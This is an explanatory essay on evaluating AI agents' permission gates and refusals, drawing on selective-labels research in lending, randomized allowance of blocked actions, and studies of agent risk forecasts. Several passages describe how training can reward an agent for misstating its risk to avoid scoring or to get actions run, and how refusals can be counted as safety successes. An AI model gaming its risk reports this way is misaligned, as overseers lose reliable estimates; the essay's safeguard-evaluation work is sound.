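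Randomness is not essential for learning in these noise-free problems. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a learner that makes no random choices and still learns whenever learning is possible. Calibration still needs randomness because the analyst has to know each action's chance of running to weight its outcome.

#### Starting too strict

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a lender that never explores and breaks even if 70% of its loans are repaid. The lender started with a high minimum credit score, collected repayment data on 10,000 people and fitted a model to the results. When the initial minimum was 650 or more, the resulting rule was essentially useless, and more data would not have helped. They also proved that a lender that starts out too strict cannot reach the best rule if no update accepts anyone the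 previous rule rejected.

They propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. They call full randomization unacceptable or unethical in practice, since a court would have to release defendants by coin flip, and they prove that it is unnecessary. A lender can accept everyone it expects to repay and a random share of the others. Similarly, a gate can let through every action it would normally allow and a random share of those it would otherwise stop.

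#### When to stop learning

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, objects that this approach leaves out the losses from exploring. Suppose a harmless run gains 0.2 units and a harmful one loses 0.8, so allowing an action is worthwhile on average if its risk of harm is below 20%. A developer thinks a new kind of command is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 40%. The average risk is 22.5%, so running one command loses 0.025 units on average, and a gate based only on that command's expected result would block it. Twenty runs would lose 0.5 units on average but would nearly always show whether the risk is 5% or 40%. If it is 5%, allowing the next thousand commands would gain 150 units on average.

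*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows how the best policy for a stream of similar cases depends on how much future rewards count. If later rewards count for less than immediate ones, the decision-maker should accept cases only while their observed success rate stays above a threshold. The threshold starts low, when a few more outcomes could change the estimate a lot, and rises as outcomes accumulate. Once the success rate falls below the threshold, the policy stops accepting cases permanently, because it no longer observes outcomes that could raise the rate.

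Some false alarms are then never corrected, and rightly so, because checking them would lose more than it would gain. But if the goal is the average reward over an endless future, the loss from any experiment becomes negligible, and Wei shows that the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance. A developer's situation is closer to the first case. Anthropic changed auto mode repeatedly within six months, so a measurement of one version may be out of date before its benefits make up for the losses it caused.

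These results don't settle how to treat severe harm. Apple tasting counts a needless stop and a harmful run as equal mistakes, and Wei's model limits the loss from any failure to one unit. Losing a database may do thousands of times as much harm as a needless stop, and it may end the project that was supposed to benefit from what was learned.

#### Where to spend the sample

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) tests exploration in simulated lending where the first model has no examples of creditworthy people from one group. In one simulation, retraining alone left the group's approval rate at 0.4%, compared with 65.5% if the lender had seen everyone's outcomes. Approving a random 1% of rejected applicants raised the group's rate to 14.9%. Choosing the 1% mostly from applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repayment raised it to 22.9%.

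This is the opposite of Stripe's choice to sample mainly near the threshold, and it worked better here because the model had given the missing group very low predictions. *Algorithmic Censoring* notes that uniform sampling would have done better if the group had been close to the threshold. So the best place to sample depends on where the model is wrong, which the developer is sampling to find out. Stripe's approach makes sense for choosing a threshold, and a more even spread for checking calibration.

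### Whether anyone may run a possibly catastrophic action

A developer who lets a stopped action run knows that her own gate flagged it as dangerous. If it destroys someone's work, she can't call the loss an accident in the usual sense. One might conclude that she has no right to run it.

If this were a general rule, it would prohibit far more than the experiment. In the earlier example of 10,000 monthly actions, the gate allowed 800 that each had a 10% risk of harm, and the allowed actions caused 260 harms in total. Letting 5% of the 200 stopped actions run would add ten runs and, if their 40% risk rating is correct, about four harms. A developer who accepts 260 harms to have a useful agent can't reject four more just because she expects them. The sampled actions may also help the user, since the agent proposed them to complete the user's task.

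The objection is stronger when the harm falls on other people. *Algorithmic Censoring* points out that a borrower approved at random may default and then be unable to get credit. A colleague whose branch the agent deletes gains nothing from a better-calibrated gate and may not know the experiment exists.

For catastrophic actions, the objection succeeds on arithmetic alone. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 harmless runs. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe. The experiment can therefore reassure the developer only if the action is safer than she feared, and otherwise it will probably cause the disaster she wanted to rule out. Stopping after 100 harmless runs would be less dangerous but would only show that the risk is below about 3%.

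Randomized allowance therefore suits harms that are frequent and that people can tolerate. Developers can make it less dangerous in several ways, but each leaves some outcomes unmeasured.

| Safeguard | Actions with little or no data | Why the estimate may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only reversible or capped actions | Irreversible actions and large amounts | People may correct errors before they do harm |
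| Sample mostly near the threshold | Actions with the highest ratings | A few runs have very large weights |
| Sample only users who consent | Actions by users who decline | Volunteers may have better backups |
| Keep an undo window | Actions that nobody can undo | Some harm appears after the window closes |

#### Reversible and capped actions

Sampling only reversible actions protects against the worst outcomes, but extrapolating the results to irreversible actions is dangerous. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 actions rated at 40% are reversible, and the developer finds a 10% harm rate in a sample of those. Ignoring sampling error, the harm rate for all 2,000 lies between 9% and 19%, so the 40% rating is too high for the group as a whole. But the rate for the 200 irreversible actions could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

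If she responds by lowering every rating to 10%, and the gate's threshold is 20%, the irreversible actions will start to run. If their true risk was 40% all along, 80 of them will cause harm.

Reversible and irreversible actions probably have different harm rates, because a reversible action does lasting harm only if the agent makes a mistake and nobody corrects it in time. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time on both kinds of action, and people reverse two-thirds of its reversible mistakes, then 10% of reversible actions do lasting harm, compared with 30% of irreversible ones. The developer can partly account for this difference by recording each mistake before anyone corrects it, but the agent may also make different kinds of mistakes with irreversible actions.

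Caps have the same weakness. If the developer samples only refunds below €20, she can learn how often the agent picks the wrong customer but not how often a €500 refund is too large.

#### Consent and undo windows

A developer could ask users to join a program in which a small share of blocked actions run. She would have to ask in advance, because users who review each sampled command before it runs will reject the ones that look dangerous. The outcomes would then again come only from actions that somebody judged safe. Like users who switch a gate off, those who join may also face different risks from other users.

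Consent also requires explaining that a command may have run because it was randomly selected. *Algorithmic Censoring* notes that a borrower may take a loan offer as a sign that the lender expects her to repay. Similarly, a user who sees a command run may assume that it passed the gate's safety test and not check the result. And a user can't consent on behalf of a colleague or customer whose data the command affects.

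An undo window lets an action take effect but gives the developer time to reverse it. For example, she can keep deleted branches for thirty days. She should then record whether the deletion would have caused harm without the backup, since the stated risk assumes there isn't one. Delaying an email for an hour gives time to catch a wrong address, but it doesn't show how the recipient would have reacted. An undo window doesn't help once an outsider has read a password or a confidential report.

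#### Changing the action instead

*Algorithmic Censoring* also considers an alternative to random approval called recourse, in which the lender tells rejected applicants what they could change to gain approval. A gate's refusal could similarly include a condition for approval, such as making a backup before deleting a branch. In a simulation where the changes really improved repayment, the excluded group's approval rate was 41.6% with recourse alone and 53.0% when random approval at 1% was added. Without exclusion, it would have been 58.6%.

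Recourse works less well when an applicant can get the model's approval without becoming more likely to repay. An agent could similarly get a command approved by rewording it without changing its effect. Even when the agent makes the action safer, the developer sees only the outcome of the revised action. If the agent backs up a branch and then deletes it without causing harm, the developer still doesn't know whether the original 40% rating was right.

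For irreversible actions, she may have to rely on replay in an isolated copy. Randomized allowance can help her judge how far to trust that copy, because she can run each sampled reversible action both live and in the copy and compare the results. If 10% cause harm live but only 4% do in the copy, the copy misses more than half of the harm and probably underestimates the harm from irreversible actions too. If the rates match, she has better grounds for trusting the copy, although irreversible actions may affect systems that the reversible ones never touched.

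## Testing an agent's own risk estimates and refusals

Replay and randomized allowance both require the exact command that a gate stopped. An agent that refuses often issues no command, so the developer has nothing to run in a restored copy or let through at random.

An agent can decline an action without stating a probability, so there may be no risk estimate to test. When it does state one, the same model makes both the forecast and the decision, so the estimate is not independent of the decision. Agents also decline for reasons other than danger, such as a vague request or a task they expect to fail, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that the agent considered the risk high.

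An agent's reasoning sometimes shows which actions it considered. *The Shadow Self* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to record whether an agent considered a risky action in its reasoning and, separately, whether it took the action. The sessions in which the agent considered the action but didn't take it are the closest thing to a list of refusals. However, the reasoning may contain only a general idea, such as deleting the stale branches, which is not specific enough for anyone to check what the outcome would have been.

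Safety scores can also treat every refusal as a success. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of agents allowed to quit a task, scores risk only on the tool calls an agent executed, and the top score requires all of them to be safe. An agent that quits before making any call meets this requirement, whether the call it avoided would have deleted a database or just listed the files in a folder.

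### One refusal, several possible actions

Suppose an agent refuses to clean up old branches. If it had gone ahead, it might have chosen any of these commands:

| Command | Chance that the agent would choose it | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete merged local branches | 50% | 1% |
| Delete merged remote branches | 30% | 6% |
| Delete all remote branches with no commits for 90 days | 20% | 35% |

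If the agent had estimated the cleanup's risk at 10%, its estimate would be ten times the true risk for the first command, less than a third of the true risk for the last, and about right for the average, which is 9.3%. Judging the estimate's accuracy requires first deciding which of these risks it was supposed to describe.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with body weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman, who argue that the outcome a person would have had at a body mass index of 20 is too vague to use in a comparison. Exercise and liposuction can both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting breastfeeding, after which some mothers continue for three months and others stop sooner or also use formula.

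*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that insisting on a specific intervention would prevent researchers from studying obesity as a cause. Similarly, a developer might want to know whether the agent's caution is useful in general, rather than for one specific command. She can average over the commands, but then she needs to know how often the agent would choose each one.

To estimate which command an agent refused to run, evaluators can restart it many times from the same point and collect the commands it proposes when it doesn't refuse. These may be safer than the ones it refused to run. Evaluators can also have the agent write down the exact command before it decides, which ties each refusal to one specific action.

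### Asking before the decision

At every step, the developer can have the agent write the exact command, then state the probability that running it would cause harm, and only then run it or decline. The software saves the command, the probability and the decision together. The record of a refused command is then as complete as that of a blocked one, and the developer can replay the command.

An evaluator should ask the agent to estimate the risk of every action, including those it goes on to run, because their outcomes provide a check on the estimates. If she asks only after a refusal, she has no outcomes to check the estimates against, and the agent will probably give a high number to fit the decision it has just announced.

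A question that asks an agent to estimate risk has to specify the harm and a period, for example, "If this command ran now, how likely is it that somebody would lose work they still needed within thirty days?" An agent asked only how confident it is may instead estimate whether the command will work.

The scale an agent uses to report risk should also distinguish between small probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models rate their confidence in an answer by choosing one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). If a developer used these classes to rate the risk of harm, a command with a 0.1% risk and one with a 9% risk would get the same label, although the second is ninety times as likely to cause harm.

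If she wants the risk of a whole session, she should ask for that separately. Suppose two deletions each have a 10% risk, and each does harm exactly when the same backup is missing. The chance of any harm is then 10%, not the 19% she would get by treating them as independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), proves the corresponding result for success, that confidence in each step can be perfectly calibrated while the product of those confidences is too high or too low for the whole task.

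Writing the command first is suitable when the danger comes from running it. But if a user asks for malware, the written program may itself be harmful, so the agent should refuse before writing it.

### When the forecaster also decides

A developer might train the agent to give better estimates by scoring them against outcomes. But an estimate can determine whether the action runs, and therefore whether the estimate can be scored. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a model of this problem by Chen and Kash. An expert forecasts the outcome of every available action, a fixed rule uses the forecasts to choose one, and the expert's score depends only on the chosen action and its outcome. The score is called proper for that rule if the expert can never expect to gain by misreporting.

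The Brier score can lose this property when some actions never run. Suppose an agent declines every action it rates above 30% risk. Its developer trains it to minimize (r − Y)², where r is its stated risk and Y is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and she assigns refusals a penalty of zero. If an action's true risk is 20%, an honest estimate receives an average penalty of 0.16. An estimate of 60% causes a refusal and receives no penalty, so the training rewards the agent for overstating the risk.

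She might instead reward the agent with 1 − (r − Y)² for each action that runs and nothing for a refusal. An action with a 40% risk then earns nothing if the agent reports the risk honestly. If it reports 30%, the action runs and earns 0.75 on average, so training rewards understating the risk. The agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because training makes whatever earns more reward more common.

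The developer can make honest risk estimates earn the best average score again by giving every declined action a known chance of running and dividing each score by that chance. The average score then no longer depends on whether the agent's estimate made the action more or less likely to run. This method requires running some declined actions at random, which can be dangerous. The developer could also train the agent only on forecasts that play no part in the decision.

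### Whether the question changes behavior

Asking for a risk estimate might itself make an agent more cautious, but the evidence is indirect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated eight tasks without asking the models for their confidence. Accuracy did not change, although the question modestly altered the internal probabilities of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. This suggests that asking does little harm to accuracy, but the comparison did not measure whether a model chose to act.

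*Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into a model's partly written reasoning, then measured whether the model answered by itself or delegated to a tool. Across 18 combinations of model and task, models delegated more often after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its behavior on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem unaided. An agent's own estimate, such as "40% risk", might sway its choices in the same way, but the experiments used inserted sentences rather than the model's own estimates.

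A developer can test whether asking an agent for risk estimates changes how often it refuses by asking in a random half of her sessions. If the agent refuses something in 10% of 1,000 sessions without the question and in 13% of 1,000 sessions with it, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 5.8 points. She can also copy the conversation and ask for the estimate only in the copy, so that the question doesn't affect the original agent's behavior. However, the estimate may differ from whatever judgment the original agent acted on.

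### Forecasts for tasks that a model declined

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, could check language models' forecasts even for tasks the models declined. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Even when the model declined, the researchers knew whether it could solve the task. They chose the contracts so that it could solve half of them.

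All the models were overconfident. Even after seeing their own failures, they predicted success on more than half of the contracts on average. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so they chose poorly mainly because the estimates were too high.

A model can also become more cautious without becoming much better at forecasting. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the offers, as a perfect forecaster would. But its predicted success rate had fallen much less than its acceptance rate, and it had become no better at telling the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. An analyst who inferred the model's estimates from its refusals would have thought it far better calibrated than it was.

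They also asked ten models to update their forecasts after every tool call in longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models distinguished success from failure significantly better at the end than at the first step. So a later estimate made with more information is not necessarily better. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

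These experiments measured whether code worked, and code that failed did no harm. A model that overestimates its chance of success may also underestimate the harm it could do, but that would have to be tested separately. For dangerous commands, the developer would have to run the declined actions in restored copies to find out what they do.

### Training an agent on its outcomes

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tests whether training improves an agent's forecasts. The agent is a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step, it writes an action and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt will succeed.

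In each of the 120 rounds of live training, the agent attempted four tasks six times each. The result of an attempt became the label for every step in it. A confidence of c, from 0 to 1, earned a score of 1 − (c − S)², where S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. No gate acted on the confidence, so the agent could not avoid a bad score by stopping an action.

The study compared agents trained with four versions of this reward against an untrained agent and a control agent rewarded for success and correct formatting but not for accurate confidence. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a random step from a successful attempt has higher confidence than a random step from a failed attempt, so guessing would score 0.5.

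| Training | Ranking score, first three steps | Brier score, all steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.250 |
| Success and format only | 0.708 | 0.253 |
| Brier reward, with a bonus for confidence near 50% | 0.761 | 0.052 |
| The same, with successes and failures weighted equally | 0.765 | 0.054 |
| Brier reward, with a bonus for confidence far from the task's average | 0.790 | 0.044 |
| The same, with successes and failures weighted equally | 0.737 | 0.047 |

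All four rewards improved the ranking, and none reduced the agent's success rate by much. The Brier score (where lower is better) fell more strikingly, but mostly because the agent learned how rarely it succeeds. The same is true of the first three steps alone, where the success rate was 20.1%. Always forecasting that rate would score 0.161, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157.

The better ranking came mainly from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. None of the four rewards met the study's preset criterion, a significant improvement in the early steps when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent did improve on this comparison in TextWorld, another text game. A permission check needs to distinguish between actions within a task, because an estimate that reflects only the task assigns the same risk to harmlessly listing branches as to deleting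 them.

The labels also measure task failure rather than harm. Every step in a failed attempt counts as a failure, even if the step itself was correct. An agent can complete its task and still do harm, for example by deleting a colleague's unfinished work along with the old branches the user asked it to remove. All the labels come from steps that ran, so replacing them with harm labels would still leave the training data without any refused actions.

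### A guarantee for the actions that run

*CASEL*, which lets an agent run actions directly if they score below a threshold, also offers a way to choose that threshold. The developer fixes K candidates in advance and measures the average loss for the n labeled actions at or below each one. She may use a threshold if

measured loss + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest average loss that she will accept. The loss is zero for a valid action and otherwise equals the severity of the consequences, from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a true average loss of at most ε.

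The proof requires the labeled actions to be independent, which limits the developer to one per session, and to come from the same distribution as the actions the agent will propose in use. *CASEL* tested the rule on one random action from each of 40,000 simulated sessions, with 20 thresholds and δ = 0.1. At a limit of 0.014, the rule let 62.3% of actions run directly, and their true average loss was 0.0035. The true loss did not exceed the limit in any test. But the statistical margin alone was about 0.010, so the rule could not certify a limit below that even with 40,000 labeled sessions.

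All of this evidence comes from a simulator that generates each action's risk and severity and has access to its outcome. The effectiveness of each safeguard is also an assumption. Human approval, for instance, is set to remove 96% of errors. When *CASEL* halved the effectiveness of every safeguard, the share of sessions with a serious side effect rose from 7.0% to 21.0%. Nobody has yet measured these values for a working agent.

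Even with perfect labels, the guarantee would not cover refusals, because it concerns the average loss among actions scored at or below the threshold. Suppose the agent starts to rate harmless remote deletions at 60% and declines them all. The guarantee would still hold for the remaining actions, as it would if the agent declined everything except reading files. The share of actions that run would fall, but this would not show whether the declined ones were dangerous.

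### The same risk can justify running or stopping

As the break-even calculation for the lost branch showed, the right decision depends on more than the risk. Lin and colleagues call the benefit of stepping in the intervention advantage:

A = E[U | intervene] − E[U | continue],

where U is the value of the eventual result. They give the example of opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be.

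Suppose an agent gives three actions a 30% risk of harm, and it is perfectly calibrated. Each refusal costs the user fifteen minutes.

| Action | Risk if run | Risk if refused | Loss if harm occurs | Average loss that refusing prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a draft that has a backup | 30% | 0% | 0.5 hours | 0.15 hours | Run |
| Email customer data to an unverified address | 30% | 0% | 100 hours | 30 hours | Refuse |
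| Restart a server that is already failing | 30% | 50% | 20 hours | −4 hours | Run |

Refusing to overwrite the draft wastes more time than it saves. Refusing to restart the server makes an outage more likely, because the server may fail without a restart. A threshold on risk would treat these actions alike. According to Lin and colleagues, such a threshold is optimal when abstaining is the only alternative and has a fixed payoff. But agents often have other options, such as asking a question or making a backup, and the value of those options changes during a session.

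In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld sessions to a chosen point and then tried each of three options: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The risk score could not distinguish these cases because it didn't measure whether the expert could still rescue the task.

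Platt scaling, which adjusts scores without changing their order, reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the average loss from choosing the wrong option. That loss fell from 0.513 to 0.094 when Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on the value of handing over instead of the risk of failure, using the same inputs and type of model.

These tests used a perfect expert, which makes handing over more valuable than usual. In a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the results of each option handed over fewer tasks than one based on failure risk (35% compared with 48%) and succeeded on more (45% compared with 37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems.

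Stopping an agent can also make it perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that correcting agents partway through a task consistently reduced performance when the agents usually succeeded without help. It improved performance by only about one to three percentage points when they usually failed. The study recommends a small pilot to measure how often an intervention rescues a failing run and how often it disrupts a successful one.
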